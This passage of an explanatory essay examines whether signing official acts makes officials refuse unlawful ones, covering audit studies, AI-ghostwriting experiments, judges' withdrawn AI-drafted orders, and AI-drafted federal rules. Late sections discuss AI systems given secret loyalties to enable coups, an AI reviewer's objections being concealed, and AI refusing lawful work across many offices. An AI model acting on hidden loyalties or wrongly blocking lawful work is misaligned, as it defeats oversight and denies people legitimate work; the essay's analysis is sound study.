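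In *What's in a Name?* (2019), Cunningham, Li and colleagues compared companies during the rule's first five months with the same companies a year earlier. Li had also co-written the British study. The sample ranged from about 2,200 to 3,200 companies, depending on the measure. The simple comparison suggested that unexplained accruals and the risk of misstated accounts had fallen. Audit fees had risen, and auditors' opinions on companies' internal financial controls seemed to have become less accurate.

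They then used two main comparison groups. The first was large companies that had already named their audit partner at shareholder meetings and published the material online, so the rule should have changed little for them. The second was companies whose audit reports came out just before the rule took effect. Eight of the nine measures of quality showed no significant change relative to these groups. The exception was that companies reported bad news in their earnings sooner. Fees rose by about 4% relative to the companies that had already named their partners, but did not rise significantly relative to the second group.

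A small or noisy study can miss a real effect, so the range of effects its data allow is more informative than the lack of significance. In Britain, unexplained accruals had fallen by 0.041 relative to the comparison companies. For scale, the typical spread among the American companies was 0.086. The American estimate, using the companies that had already named their partners, was consistent with anything from a fall of 0.019 to a rise of 0.014. The American rule could still have had a modest benefit, but probably less than half of the British one.

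Other American studies fit this pattern. Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019), in *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, reported better audits, higher fees and shorter delays in the first year, but Cunningham and colleagues pointed out that the study compared results over time without a separate control group. *Does the Disclosure of an Audit Engagement Partner's Name Improve the Audit* (2021) followed companies for up to three years after the rule took effect. It also found some improvement over time, but not a statistically significant one when compared with British companies.

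### Why did the British and American results differ?

A British partner signs the audit opinion itself, while an American partner is named on a form that few people read, perhaps weeks after the audit. If signing itself changes what people do, the American rule left out the important part. Investor groups that had wanted a signature would favour this explanation, and it is plausible.

American partners may also have had less room to improve, because they already faced inspections, penalties and a greater risk of lawsuits than British partners did. Accounting firms also punished bad work internally. In *Consequences of Low-Quality Audits for Engagement Partners*, Aobdia and Petacchi studied a period when partners' names were not public and found that after a company had to correct its accounts, its audit partner was more likely to change, and so were partners on other companies' audits.

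Neither explanation fits the Dutch result well. Dutch partners signed, and Blay and colleagues describe the legal and accounting environment as similar to Britain's, yet audits did not noticeably improve. The British improvement may have depended on something else about Britain in 2009, such as the financial crisis, which might have affected its companies differently from those in the comparison countries. Audits improved under a signature rule in only one of the two countries, which is weak evidence for a general theory.

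A more recent study suggests that publicity can have an effect without naming an individual. *Audit regulation and auditors' behaviour* (2025) examined an American rule that made auditors disclose how long they had worked for a client. It found some evidence of more cautious accounts and better audits, even where the auditor had not worked for the client long, probably because auditors expected more scrutiny in general.

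### Warnings from auditors

Auditors who seriously doubt that a company will survive the coming year add a "going concern" warning to their report. This resembles an official's refusal, because the client usually wants a report without the warning and the auditor declines to sign one. Comey similarly offered to certify only a modified surveillance programme.

*U.S. Audit partner identification and auditor reporting* (2022) found that auditors gave more of these warnings after the American naming rule took effect, including more false alarms about companies that then survived. This suggests that putting people's names on a judgement can make them more defensive without making them more accurate. Certifying officers who must repay bad payments have a similar incentive to hold up good ones.

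But the naming rule may not have caused the extra warnings. At about the same time, a new accounting standard changed what managers had to disclose about doubts over their company's survival. Cunningham and colleagues left going-concern warnings out of their study for that reason.

### How could researchers study refusal?

These studies are weak evidence about whether signing makes officials refuse. The people in the puzzle experiments knew their own scores and could earn money by lying. An official usually vouches for information that came from other people, and the temptation is to please a superior or keep a job. Auditors face pressure from clients, but they can add a warning or qualify their opinion, whereas by 1:20 in the morning Reuveni could only sign the brief or not sign it.

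A better experiment would give government lawyers the same file, containing a proposed payment that a supporting memo misdescribes, and a message from a superior urging them to let it through. The researchers would randomly assign each lawyer to one of four tasks:

1. Approve the payment without being named.
2. Answer detailed questions about the file, then approve the payment without being named.
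3. Sign an order to make the payment.
4. Sign a certificate that the payment is lawful and the memo accurate.

If the second group refused much more often than the first, studying the file would explain much of the effect. Comparing the first and third groups would show the effect of putting a name to an order, and comparing the third and fourth would show the effect of vouching for its basis.

Half of each group would also learn that a colleague would take over if they refused. Lawyers who object only to making a false statement should refuse just as often, but those who want to stop the payment would have less reason to refuse, because refusing would no longer stop it.

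Some lawyers would have to receive files with nothing wrong in them. Otherwise a certificate that made everyone timid would look like a success.

The experiment would also need many lawyers. If 10% refused to approve the payment and 20% refused to certify it, researchers would need about 200 in each of those two groups for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Volunteers would also know that their jobs were not at risk.

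A natural experiment would show how officials act under real pressure. If a government began requiring personal certificates for one kind of payment but not for a similar kind, researchers could compare how often officials refused, delayed or passed the work to a colleague for each kind, before and after the change. They would need the drafts as well as the signed papers, because an official who gets a false sentence removed before signing never has to refuse.

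## Do people who sign AI-drafted text treat it as their own?

People who sign AI-drafted text often do not treat it as their own. In experiments, people who received AI-written text mostly felt that it did not belong to them, but many still published it under their own names. In 2025, two US federal judges issued orders with serious errors after their staff used AI tools, and withdrew the orders only when lawyers in the cases pointed out the mistakes.

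### The AI ghostwriter effect

Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023), in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, tested this with postcards. In July 2022 they asked 30 people to imagine that they were visiting New York and to produce four postcards to a friend, one by each of these methods:

1. Write the postcard without help.
2. Take a text from GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and change up to 30 words of it.
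3. Choose one of three GPT-3 texts.
4. Accept a single GPT-3 text as it stood.

Participants uploaded each postcard to a website with a blank author field. They also marked, on a scale from "me" to "AI", who the text should belong to.

Most of the 30 participants felt that the postcards GPT-3 had written belonged to the AI. But for each of the three AI methods, only six or seven participants mentioned the AI in the author field, and most of the others gave their own names. The researchers called this mismatch the AI ghostwriter effect. One participant thought that leaving out the AI was fine "as long as the person using the AI reviews the text". Another worried that people would take offence at a message the sender couldn't be bothered to type.

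Participants who felt more in control of a text tended to regard it as more their own. But those who edited a GPT-3 text did not claim significantly more ownership than those who accepted one unchanged, even though 30 words is a fair part of a postcard of 100 to 200 words. With only 30 participants, the study could have missed a modest difference. Still, a minister who changes a few phrases in a clerk's letter may not feel that her changes make it hers.

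In December 2022 the researchers ran a second study with 96 people. Each person received two ready-made postcards, one supposedly by an AI and the other by a human ghostwriter called Sasha, but GPT-3 had written both. This time participants chose the author from a menu that included their own name, "AI", "GPT-3", "Human" and "Sasha". Of the 96 participants, 71 credited the AI and 79 credited the human ghostwriter. Participants also claimed slightly more ownership of the text when they thought an AI had written it (*d* ≈ 0.2).

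The paper reports that people were significantly more likely to credit the human, but its test statistic of 31.92 is too large to come from these counts. The test it names, McNemar's, uses only the people who treated the two ghostwriters differently. If *b* people credited only Sasha and *c* credited only the AI, the statistic is

(b − c)² ÷ (b + c)

Here b − c is 8, so the statistic can't exceed 64 ÷ 8 = 8. The difference might be real, but it could also be chance if many people switched in each direction.

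The menu seems to have mattered more. Among participants who accepted a GPT-3 text unchanged, 23% named the AI when given a blank field and 74% did when given a menu. The comparison is rough because the second study used different people and took place just after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when many more people thought of AI as something that writes. But it suggests that not everyone who left out the AI in the first study was hiding it, and that some may not have thought of it as a possible author without seeing it listed.

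A postcard about an imaginary trip doesn't certify anything, and government letters normally leave off the ghostwriter's name. The more useful result for official papers is that, in the second study, feeling that the text belonged to the AI correlated only weakly (0.24) with naming the AI as an author. A person's name on a text is therefore weak evidence that the person regards it as their own.

### What makes AI-written text feel like one's own?

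*Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) reports that people can feel more ownership of AI-written text if the software encourages them to write longer instructions. It also describes an earlier finding that people feel less ownership when an AI writes the text than when it edits theirs. Both results make sense if people recognise a text as theirs when they supplied much of its content. An official who gave a drafter two pages of reasons would probably recognise those reasons in the finished letter, even if the drafter chose the wording.

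*Who Owns the Text?* (2026) compared writing alone with writing with two kinds of AI help. Generic suggestions lowered people's ownership scores by 1.03 points, and coaching from a persona lowered them by 0.85. Personalizing the help raised scores by 0.43 on average, and by more for the coaching than for the suggestions. Draxler and colleagues found no benefit from personalization, but they compared two groups of about 15 people, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

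Personalization is a doubtful remedy for officials, because they can feel that a text is their own without knowing whether it is true. Suppose the transport minister's office trains a drafting tool on her old letters, and the next reply about the bus route sounds exactly like her. She may feel that the letter is hers, but she knows no more about the passenger counts than before.

### Two withdrawn court orders

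On 30 June 2025 Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, refused to dismiss a lawsuit in which investors accused the drug company CorMedix of misleading them. Three weeks later a lawyer for the company wrote to him about errors in the opinion, alleging that he had misstated the outcomes of three earlier cases, ABA Journal reported. The opinion also attributed to the defendants two quotations that nobody had accused them of making, according to Senator Grassley, who later wrote to Neals about the case.

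Neals withdrew the opinion the next day, saying the court had entered it in error. In late August he issued a corrected opinion and again refused to dismiss the suit, according to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*. He was evidently willing to defend his conclusion, but some of the support he had published for it was false.

The Mississippi judge Henry Wingate had a similar problem that July. According to News From The States, he issued an order on the 20th that temporarily stopped the state from enforcing a law against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools. The order named plaintiffs and defendants who were not parties to the case, misquoted the statute, and referred to sworn statements by people who had not appeared in the case. The defendants asked him to correct it, and he replaced it on 23 July. In a later order he called the mistakes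 "clerical".

The company's lawyer in New Jersey had not mentioned AI in his letter. Neither judge publicly confirmed that AI was involved until October, after Charles Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, had asked them about it.

Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research on the opinion without permission or disclosure, violating both the judge's policy and the law school's. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to compile public information from the case file. Wingate's order is therefore closer to AI-drafted text than Neals's opinion is, although the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* describes staff as having used AI to draft both.

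Both judges said the errors got through because an early draft in each case went onto the public docket without the several rounds of review, including citation checks, that their chambers normally carry out.

### How the judges described their own responsibility

Neals called the release of the opinion "human error" and devoted much of his letter to the intern's breach of the rules. He described the experience as "most unfortunate and unforeseeable", but added that he took seriously his responsibility to ensure opinions are accurate. "Unforeseeable" is hard to accept, because he had already banned AI from research and drafting in his chambers, so he must have foreseen that somebody might use it. He had told staff about the ban only orally and has since put it in writing.

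Wingate blamed "a lapse in human oversight" and was more direct about his own part. "It is my job to ensure the veracity of all cases cited," he wrote of his opinions and orders.

Neither judge said whether he had read the draft before it went out, which is a serious omission because The Washington Times (2025) reports that the judges themselves signed the rulings. A judge who read the draft missed the errors himself, and one who didn't signed a ruling he had not read. Either way, the extra review his clerks missed was only part of what went wrong.

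Grassley was unimpressed by the references to staff. In his speech, published in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, he said that a lawyer can't excuse a bad brief by blaming a paralegal, and that judges' names go on their orders and "the buck stops with them." Before the letters came out, former federal judge Shira Scheindlin told the ABA Journal that she was almost certain AI had caused the errors, and that she had never heard of a judge or law clerk making up a case.

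Issuing the wrong draft is an old kind of mistake, and both judges acted quickly once somebody complained. Grassley accepted that they meant to prevent it from happening again. But the wrong-draft explanation is convenient for the judges, because it makes the failure one of office filing procedure rather than the judge's judgment.

The judges' letters of explanation, dated a day apart, both contain the sentence "It was a draft that should have never been docketed." Their accounts of normal review and their footnotes about citation-checking software are also almost identical. The judges probably worked from a shared text, or one borrowed from the other. That isn't improper if the statements were true of both offices, but it shows how ordinary it is for people to sign another person's words, even in a letter taking responsibility for a text that someone else prepared.

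Wingate's new procedure is the more useful of the two remedies. A second law clerk now reviews every draft before he sees it, and staff attach a printed copy of each case the draft cites. Staff should discover an invented case at once, because they won't find a copy to print. Wingate can also check the draft against the printouts, while the reviewers of the Carter Page applications had nothing comparable. Misstated holdings will be harder to catch, because somebody has to read the case and compare it with the draft.

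In both cases, litigants with good lawyers caught the errors. Grassley worried that a poor party, or one without a lawyer, might never have found them. He is probably right, since the New Jersey opinion stood for three weeks even though the losing side had lawyers who could find its errors.

### Lawyers who sign for governments

Lawyers have faced harsher consequences. In July 2025 Anna Manasco, a federal judge in Alabama, reprimanded three lawyers at Butler Snow, a private firm defending the state's former prison commissioner. One had used ChatGPT to find citations for two court papers without checking them, and some were fictitious. Manasco also held responsible two colleagues whose names were on the papers and who had not checked the citations either. She removed all three from the case and referred them to the state bar.

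The lawyer who added the citations could most easily have checked them. But if Manasco had punished only him, a firm could have left all the checking to one person and put other people's names on the filing for show. Punishing his colleagues as well gives every named lawyer a reason to ask who has looked up the cases.

### Do certificates about AI add anything?

Some judges now require lawyers to make a specific statement about AI. After Grassley's inquiry, Judge John Cronan in New York began requiring lawyers to disclose any use of AI and to certify that they "personally reviewed the filing for accuracy".

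Much of the new certificate duplicates Rule 11, under which a signer already certifies that they made a reasonable inquiry into the law and the facts. A lawyer who cites an invented case without looking it up has almost certainly broken that rule, whether ChatGPT or an associate made the case up.

Cronan's version does make the lawyer disclose how the paper was produced, which Rule 11 does not require, and state that he or she personally did the review. The second requirement restores something like the old "has read" clause in Cronan's courtroom. A judge can test that statement more easily than a claim of reasonable inquiry. If a lawyer admits that only a junior colleague looked at the filing, the certificate was false, and the judge need not decide how much inquiry was reasonable.

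In the postcard studies, people named the AI much more often when a form listed it than when they faced a blank space. So a court that puts a yes-or-no question about AI on its filing form would probably get more disclosures than one that relies on a general duty of candour. Lawyers have more to lose than people writing postcards, though, and some will keep quiet if they expect a judge to distrust any filing prepared with AI.

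Disclosure also becomes less informative as AI spreads. Neals pointed out in a footnote that ordinary research tools now include AI that their users can't avoid, and both judges' citation checkers contain it. If nearly every lawyer has to answer yes, the answer won't help a judge decide which papers to examine. Staff will then paste the certificate into every filing, much as FBI staff reused the text of the exigent letters. Florida's clause, which certifies that the authorities in a filing exist and are accurately cited, will stay useful longer because it covers the filing's content, whichever tool produced it.

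None of these certificates binds judges. On 31 July 2025 the federal courts' administrative office issued interim guidance suggesting that people in the courts who use AI consider whether to disclose it. Grassley urged judges to hold themselves to the standard they set for lawyers. A judge who required lawyers to sign a certificate of personal review could hardly object to signing one. But it would be unusual for a judge to do so, because the parties normally have to presume that a judge has considered what he decides.

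### Drafting regulations with Gemini

The Transportation Department has gone further than the two judges' staff, because its leaders planned the use of AI. In January 2026 ProPublica reported, based on internal records and interviews with six employees, that the department intended to draft federal regulations with Google's Gemini.

More than 100 employees attended a demonstration in December 2025. According to one of them, the presenter said that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. He asked the audience for a topic and typed in some keywords. Gemini then produced something resembling a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document in which an agency announces and explains a proposed rule. One employee recalled that the text of the regulation itself seemed to be missing.

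At a meeting in January, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said it should take no more than 20 minutes to get a draft rule out of Gemini. According to notes of the meeting, he said, "We don't need the perfect rule on XYZ. We want good enough," and added, "We're flooding the zone." He wanted drafts ready for White House review within 30 days.

The case for drafting rules with AI is partly reasonable. Writing a rule can take years, delays to a safety rule can lead to deaths, and many rules make small changes that don't need polished prose. Bridget Dooling, who studies administrative law at Ohio State University, told ProPublica that it made sense for agencies to try the tools, though with a lot of scepticism.

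The presenter seemed most willing to automate the agency's reasons for its rules. One employee remembered him dismissing most of what goes into the introductions to the department's rules as "word salad". But an agency uses the introduction to explain why it chose a rule and to answer the public's objections, and a court reads it to decide whether the agency acted rationally. In the demonstration, Gemini apparently wrote an explanation for a rule that nobody had yet written. An official who issues such a document asserts reasons that may not have played any part in the decision. A Tech Policy Press commentary published that February noted that courts insist the agency, not the computer, remains responsible for policy decisions. It argued that Zerzan misunderstood the standard of review if he was willing to accept inaccurate or inconsistent analysis.

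The plan also leaves little time for checking. If a rule and its explanation come to 40,000 words, an employee reading 250 words a minute needs 160 minutes to read them once, eight times as long as Gemini takes to write them. Verifying the engineering and the legal citations would take much longer. An office that generates drafts as fast as Gemini can write them will either build up a backlog or stop reading carefully. One employee took the presenter to mean that staff would simply "proofread this machine product". The department had also lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since Trump returned to office, including more than 100 lawyers, so fewer people were available even to proofread.

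Neither the department nor Zerzan answered ProPublica's request for comment. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Administrative Rulemaking, Guidance, and Enforcement Procedures* (2026), published in April, says "higher quality rulemaking" outweighs any delay from added procedural steps. That is a higher standard than "good enough", but the department wasn't replying to the criticism, since it had proposed the procedures in May 2025. They may still slow Zerzan down, because the department must now give the public an extra round of comment on its most expensive rules, and using Gemini can't shorten that round.

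Other agencies have similar tools. The Treasury reported one that can draft regulatory documents and pick out regulations to repeal, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026). The advocacy group Public Citizen describes SweetREX, a deregulation tool that could draft proposed and final rules, leaving human approval to the agency's discretion. The Center for Progressive Reform refers to SweetREX's use by the housing department and the consumer finance regulator.

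By August 2026, agencies seemed to be using AI in rulemaking mainly to handle public comments, according to a Bloomberg report excerpted in SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). The Transportation Department was using it to sort comments and detect their tone. Former officials warned that courts might overturn the resulting rules, because agencies must show reasoned decision-making and people usually can't explain how an AI system reached a conclusion.

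This objection is weaker than it sounds when AI is used for drafting, because nobody can fully explain how a human drafter arrived at a sentence either, and a court can judge the reasons on the page. It is stronger when AI is used to sort comments. An agency has to answer the significant objections to its rule, and an official who sees only an AI summary cannot notice an objection the summary left out. If the agency then uses AI to draft its reply, the official may approve a text whose basis no person in the agency has examined.

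### Did anyone refuse to sign?

Transportation employees objected anonymously to the Gemini plan, and one called it "wildly irresponsible". ProPublica did not report that any of them had refused to sign or pass on a draft. An employee briefed on the matter said that the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which was still unpublished.

In the court cases, errors were discovered only after a signer had released the document. Judges Neals and Wingate then disowned the texts. Ashcroft similarly claimed later that he had certified the surveillance programme under a "misimpression", but the judges, unlike him, had the power to remove the false statements and did so.

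These cases can't show how often people stop a bad AI draft before signing. A judge who notices an invented case will normally cross it out and speak to the clerk, and nobody outside the office will hear of it. The judge also doesn't need to refuse, because the clerk works for him and must fix the draft. Reuveni had to refuse openly because his superiors kept the disputed argument in the brief. The Transportation Department's staff are in a position more like Reuveni's, because their superiors want the drafts.

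## Would approving an AI-drafted act still prompt a refusal?

An official who knew that an AI-drafted act was false or unlawful would probably still refuse to sign it, for the same reasons as Comey in 2004 or Reuveni in 2025. But fewer officials would know, because those who refused in the past learned of the flaw from their own work or from colleagues who had checked the analysis. An agency that uses AI for both drafting and review may no longer have such colleagues. There seems to be no well-documented refusal of an AI-drafted act yet, so this argument rests on the older cases.

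### Did it matter who wrote the draft?

In the main American refusals, the officials who refused had not written the text, so writing it can't have been what prompted them to refuse. Addington wrote the authorization that Comey would not certify, Clark wrote the letter that Rosen and Donoghue rejected, and Reuveni's superiors supplied the brief he wouldn't sign. If Clark had used a chatbot to write his letter, Donoghue could have sent the same reply, because the letter would still have claimed that the department had found "significant concerns" when he knew it had not.

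Being publicly named can't have been essential either. The surveillance programme was secret, so only the few people with access to it would have seen Comey's name on the certificate.

A person who signs a statement such as "This programme is lawful" makes that assertion and answers for it, whether a lawyer or a language model wrote it. Judge Manasco took this view in Alabama when she punished two lawyers who had not used ChatGPT themselves but whose names were on the papers.

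The signer may still not feel that the words are theirs. In the postcard experiments, most people felt that an AI's text belonged to the AI, but many put their own names on it anyway. An official who feels little connection with a text may not see much need to refuse it. But some people feel answerable for words they don't consider their own, as King Baudouin did with the Belgian abortion law.

Officials may even find it easier to refuse an AI draft than a colleague's. Bybee signed the interrogation memos partly because he trusted Yoo and Philbin, and Goldsmith and Philbin later seemed embarrassed to tell Comey how poor their friend Yoo's work was. Officials don't have to protect a language model's reputation. Signers who have heard about AI inventing court cases may also check an AI draft more carefully than a trusted deputy's, at least until they get used to the tool.

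### Who would find the flaw?

Comey's decisions suggest that an official has to know about a flaw to refuse over it. He refused in 2004 but later certified the Carter Page applications. Both times he had to make an assertion, sign it and answer for it, but only in 2004 did colleagues tell him what was wrong. One man's decisions are weak evidence, though Ashcroft also kept signing while only Yoo was advising him.

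The warning in 2004 also depended on a change of staff. Philbin got access to the programme only when Yoo resigned, and then noticed what Yoo had left out. An AI drafter would not have resigned. The White House was trying to limit the number of people with access, and it could have used the same AI drafter for the whole life of the programme without letting in a second lawyer. A newer model might have found the mistake in the old opinions, but only if someone had asked it to review them.

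Human staff can also object before a paper reaches the signer. Suppose 24 people help to research, write and check a false certificate, and each has a 3% chance of raising a serious objection, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one of them objects is

1 − 0.97²⁴ ≈ 0.52

If AI does most of the work and only two people handle the certificate, the chance falls to about 6%:

1 − 0.97² ≈ 0.06

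These numbers are invented. Many people also handled the Page applications without stopping them, and a large staff makes it easier to find a willing substitute signer. Still, an agency that has fewer people work on a paper loses most of its chances of an early warning.

AI would also speed up redrafting. On the night Reuveni refused to sign, his superiors took about twelve hours to produce an outline and several drafts. With an AI system, they could have answered each objection within a minute. Some of the new versions might have been improvements, but a determined superior could also keep rewording the document until the signer accepts it, without changing what the act does. The Adams motion did something similar by attributing the reasons for dismissal to Bove, so that the other two signers asserted less. After reading ten such versions late at night, a tired lawyer may find no sentence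 that is plainly false.

Finally, AI could weaken the threat of resignation, which probably did more than the refusals themselves to change presidents' minds in 2004 and 2021. Trump decided that appointing Clark was not worth "the breakage". If AI systems could keep handling the department's cases and drafting its memos after its senior lawyers resigned, the resignations would cause less disruption. They would still embarrass the president, which might be enough to change his mind.

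### Replacing officials who can say no

Several legal scholars have worried about losing officials who can resist. In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) list reasons why human subordinates sometimes defy a president. The law protects them from punishment at work for refusing to break it, a later administration may prosecute them if they obey, and they have their own moral and political commitments. By default, the authors argue, AI systems in government would have none of these reasons to resist and would not leak to the press, and developers would build them to be obedient.

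A Lawfare article also argues that nobody can meaningfully punish an AI, and quotes Goldsmith, who called the threat of criminal sanctions for subordinates "a very powerful check on executive branch officials". Another Lawfare article says that a career civil servant's disclosure about military aid to Ukraine led to Trump's first impeachment. Schneier on Security's *It’s Time to Worry About DOGE’s AI Plans* (2025) describes the idea of replacing "dedicated and principled civil servants" with AI agents as new, and notes that a president's sweeping orders often have no real effect at first.

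These arguments are strongest for AI agents that carry out orders by themselves. They are weaker when an AI drafts an act and a human signs it, because the signer can still go to prison, lose a job or have a bad conscience. They are probably weaker still for most government uses of AI. The Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* (2026) cites an official inventory that listed 3,611 uses across the executive branch in April, but the total doesn't show how many involve drafting official acts.

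Keeping a human signer may not be enough, though. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) warned that rules requiring a person to approve an AI's decisions could lead to "mere rubber-stamping". Rozenshtein, a former junior lawyer in the Justice Department's national security division, thought the bureaucracy's slowness and independence might safeguard against tyranny. He imagined agencies checking every memo against the president's preferences, using a model trained on the president's speeches, orders and posts.

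Goldsmith, one of the officials who resisted in 2004, questioned Rozenshtein about this in *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. Rozenshtein described the model as an "oracle" that officials would have to consult before carrying out a policy. Goldsmith was not sure how anyone could train a system on a president's preferences, and he was very sceptical that the government could build one within three to five years. He also pointed out that presidents, unlike bureaucrats, are elected. He thought a system constrained by law would be a stronger form of presidential control, not a dictatorship.

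Rozenshtein replied that the system need not be perfect, only better than human subordinates at doing what the president wants. He accepted that it would be least useful for prominent decisions, where the president's close advisers already know his views. The refusals over the Georgia letter and the Adams motion involved decisions of that kind. The system would make more difference to an asylum ruling or a customs charge, where a refusal would rarely make the news. Rozenshtein also expected courts to keep requiring a "carbon-based life form" to represent the government, so a person would still have to take responsibility for its filings.

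Goldsmith's most interesting objection was that officials learn by deliberating, and that what they learn can include facts the president may not know. His own experience supports this, because Bush apparently learned the full extent of the department's concerns only when Comey met him in March 2004. A model trained on Bush's earlier statements would have correctly predicted that he wanted the programme renewed, but it could not have predicted that he would change parts of it five days after hearing Comey and Mueller out.

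### Could an AI system refuse instead?

An AI reviewer might have caught what Yoo left out. A system that can search legal texts is well suited to checking whether an opinion ignores a relevant section of a statute or a leading case such as *Youngstown*. It could have done this in November 2001, before Ashcroft had signed most of his certificates. A superior also cannot threaten an AI system's job, the way Reuveni's superiors in effect threatened his.

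In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Winter and two co-authors argue that developers should design AI agents to refuse illegal acts, especially in government. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when it serves the person giving the orders. Under their proposal, a government might have to show that an agent follows the law before using it in a sensitive role. They compare an agent's refusal to soldiers' duty to disobey some unlawful orders and civil servants' right to refuse them, though the extent of that right is unclear. They would let an agent take some legal risks, and think it should probably consult human lawyers in some cases.

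It is hard to decide whose view of the law the agent should follow. OLC's opinions bind the executive branch, so a system that followed the law as the government understood it in 2002 would have treated Yoo's memos as correct. O'Keefe and his co-authors ask in Lawfare whether OLC needs reform to stop biased opinions from approving harmful uses of AI. A system that could reject OLC's advice would avoid the problem, but it would set its own legal judgement against that of an elected president's lawyers.

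An AI system that refused might also be wrong. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) notes that people often expect subordinates to question illegal or unethical orders, but disagree about where obedience should end. The commissioners in Otero County refused to certify a valid election, and a court corrected them within days. But if thousands of offices used the same AI system, one mistaken view of the law could hold up lawful work in all of them.

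Whoever controls the system can also influence what it finds. Yoo told Philbin that "they" wanted the disputed sections in the interrogation memo, and a White House could write a similar preference into an AI reviewer's instructions, for example by telling it to assume that the surveillance act is only a "safe harbor". Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* describes a worse possibility, in which the head of an AI company gives the company's systems secret loyalties that nobody else can detect. It recommends that developers' published rules and government contracts require AI systems to follow the law. In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, O'Keefe (2026) proposes requiring congressional approval before the executive branch uses advanced systems in the functions most open to abuse.

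Even an honest reviewer's warning has to reach the signer. Goldsmith's first warnings to the White House probably never reached Bush. An AI system's warning is easier to hide, because the person who ordered the draft can read it, ask for another version and send the signer only the last one. Comey could resign, go to the press or speak to the president, but an AI reviewer's objection puts little pressure on a president unless a person hears about it and acts.

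### March 2004 with an AI drafter

Suppose an AI system had written the authorizations and legal opinions from October 2001 onwards and had repeated two of Yoo's mistakes by leaving out the 15-day wartime exception and describing the NSA's activities inaccurately. The outcome in March 2004 would have depended on who reviewed the work. The three versions that follow are reasoning, not evidence.

In the first version, AI drafts the opinion and independent lawyers review it. The lawyers read the surveillance act, find the exception and ask why the opinion leaves it out. They also visit the NSA, as Philbin did, and learn that the agency's activities don't match the description. They tell Comey, and he refuses to certify the programme. They might well have told Ashcroft two years earlier. But this version depends on the White House letting several lawyers into the programme from the start, which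 it would not do.

In the second version, AI drafts and reviews while the official only approves. The reviewing system flags the missing exception, and the drafting system rewrites the opinion around Congress's authorization of force, much as Goldsmith and Philbin did. The new opinion is better, but Comey never learns that the old one was bad. Neither system detects the inaccurate description, because the opinion matches the authorization and nobody has given the systems the NSA's records. Comey gets a two-page summary and a note that the review found no outstanding problems, and he probably signs.

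A small change could make this the best of the three. If the reviewing system had had full access to the NSA's records and had reported directly to the Attorney General, it might have found the mismatch within a month, and Comey could have learned about it without Philbin or Goldsmith.

In the third version, AI drafts the act, but the official must write and sign a statement of its legal basis, explaining in their own words what the NSA is doing, which law permits it and what the best counterargument is. Ashcroft learned about the programme on the day he first certified it, so he could not honestly have written more than a few sentences. In March 2004 Comey would try to explain why bulk collection was lawful and find that he couldn't. Gonzales's request for a letter had a similar effect on Goldsmith. But if Comey knew the programme only from the AI's description, he might write a careful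 and sincere statement about something the NSA wasn't doing.

| Part of authorship | AI drafts, lawyers review | AI drafts and reviews | AI drafts, official writes the legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composing the text | No | No | Only the statement |
| Knowing its basis | Yes, through the reviewers | Only what the summary includes | The law, and the facts if the official can check them |
| Asserting it as one's own | Yes | On paper | Yes |
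| Being publicly named | No, because the programme is secret | No | No |
| Being answerable | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Comey is accountable in every version, but he would probably sign in the second. Bush could also have bypassed a refusal in any version by turning to Gonzales, as he did in reality.

### Which safeguards would help?

Independent human review would probably help most, because the other safeguards work poorly if nobody has discovered the problem. The reviewers in 2004 found the flaws by redoing the analysis, so at least some reviewers should write their own analysis before they see the AI's. This doubles the work for those acts, but it also keeps lawyers in practice, since people who never draft opinions may lose the skill of finding flaws in them. By contrast, according to *USDOT Plans on Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Write Regulations* (2026), the Transportation Department's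 AI enthusiasts imagine staff monitoring "AI-to-AI interactions" instead of doing substantive work on rules. Reviewers also need protection from being removed by the person who wants the act.

Signers and reviewers also need access to the underlying facts. Donoghue had the investigators' own reports when he rejected Clark's letter, whereas the lawyers who reviewed the Page applications had only what the FBI told them. Wider access increases the risk of leaks, which is a serious problem in intelligence work, and reading records takes time. AI can help by letting an official search thousands of pages for something the draft omits. The official should have another way to search them, because the system that left a fact out of the draft may also leave it out of its answer.

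*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) raises the possibility that AI agents will use forms of legal reasoning that others cannot understand. A signer could then have every relevant record and still not know why an act is lawful. Governments should refuse to rely on such reasoning for serious acts, even though this would mean rejecting some correct arguments.

Requiring reasons in the signer's own words is a good way to make an official study a paper, but it is slow. If Theresa May had spent fifteen minutes writing reasons for each of her nine or so daily warrants, she would have needed about two hours and twenty minutes a day. The requirement is also easy to evade, because an AI system can write the signer's "own words". Judges Neals and Wingate sent the Senate nearly identical explanations, with no sign that a machine was involved. A reviewer could make evasion harder by questioning the signer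 in person for ten minutes, but busy ministers would resist this, so it makes sense only for rare and serious acts.

If the law requires one named official to sign personally, as Japan's does with its justice minister, a superior can't look for someone more willing. But the rule doesn't make the official read anything, and it gives a great deal of power to one person's conscience or prejudice. It also causes problems when that person is ill. If Ashcroft had been the only lawful signer, the surveillance would have had to lapse, or the White House would have had even more reason to take the papers to his hospital bed. The law should therefore name one deputy and say exactly when that person takes over. Goldsmith's memo on "absence or disability" left that timing unclear.

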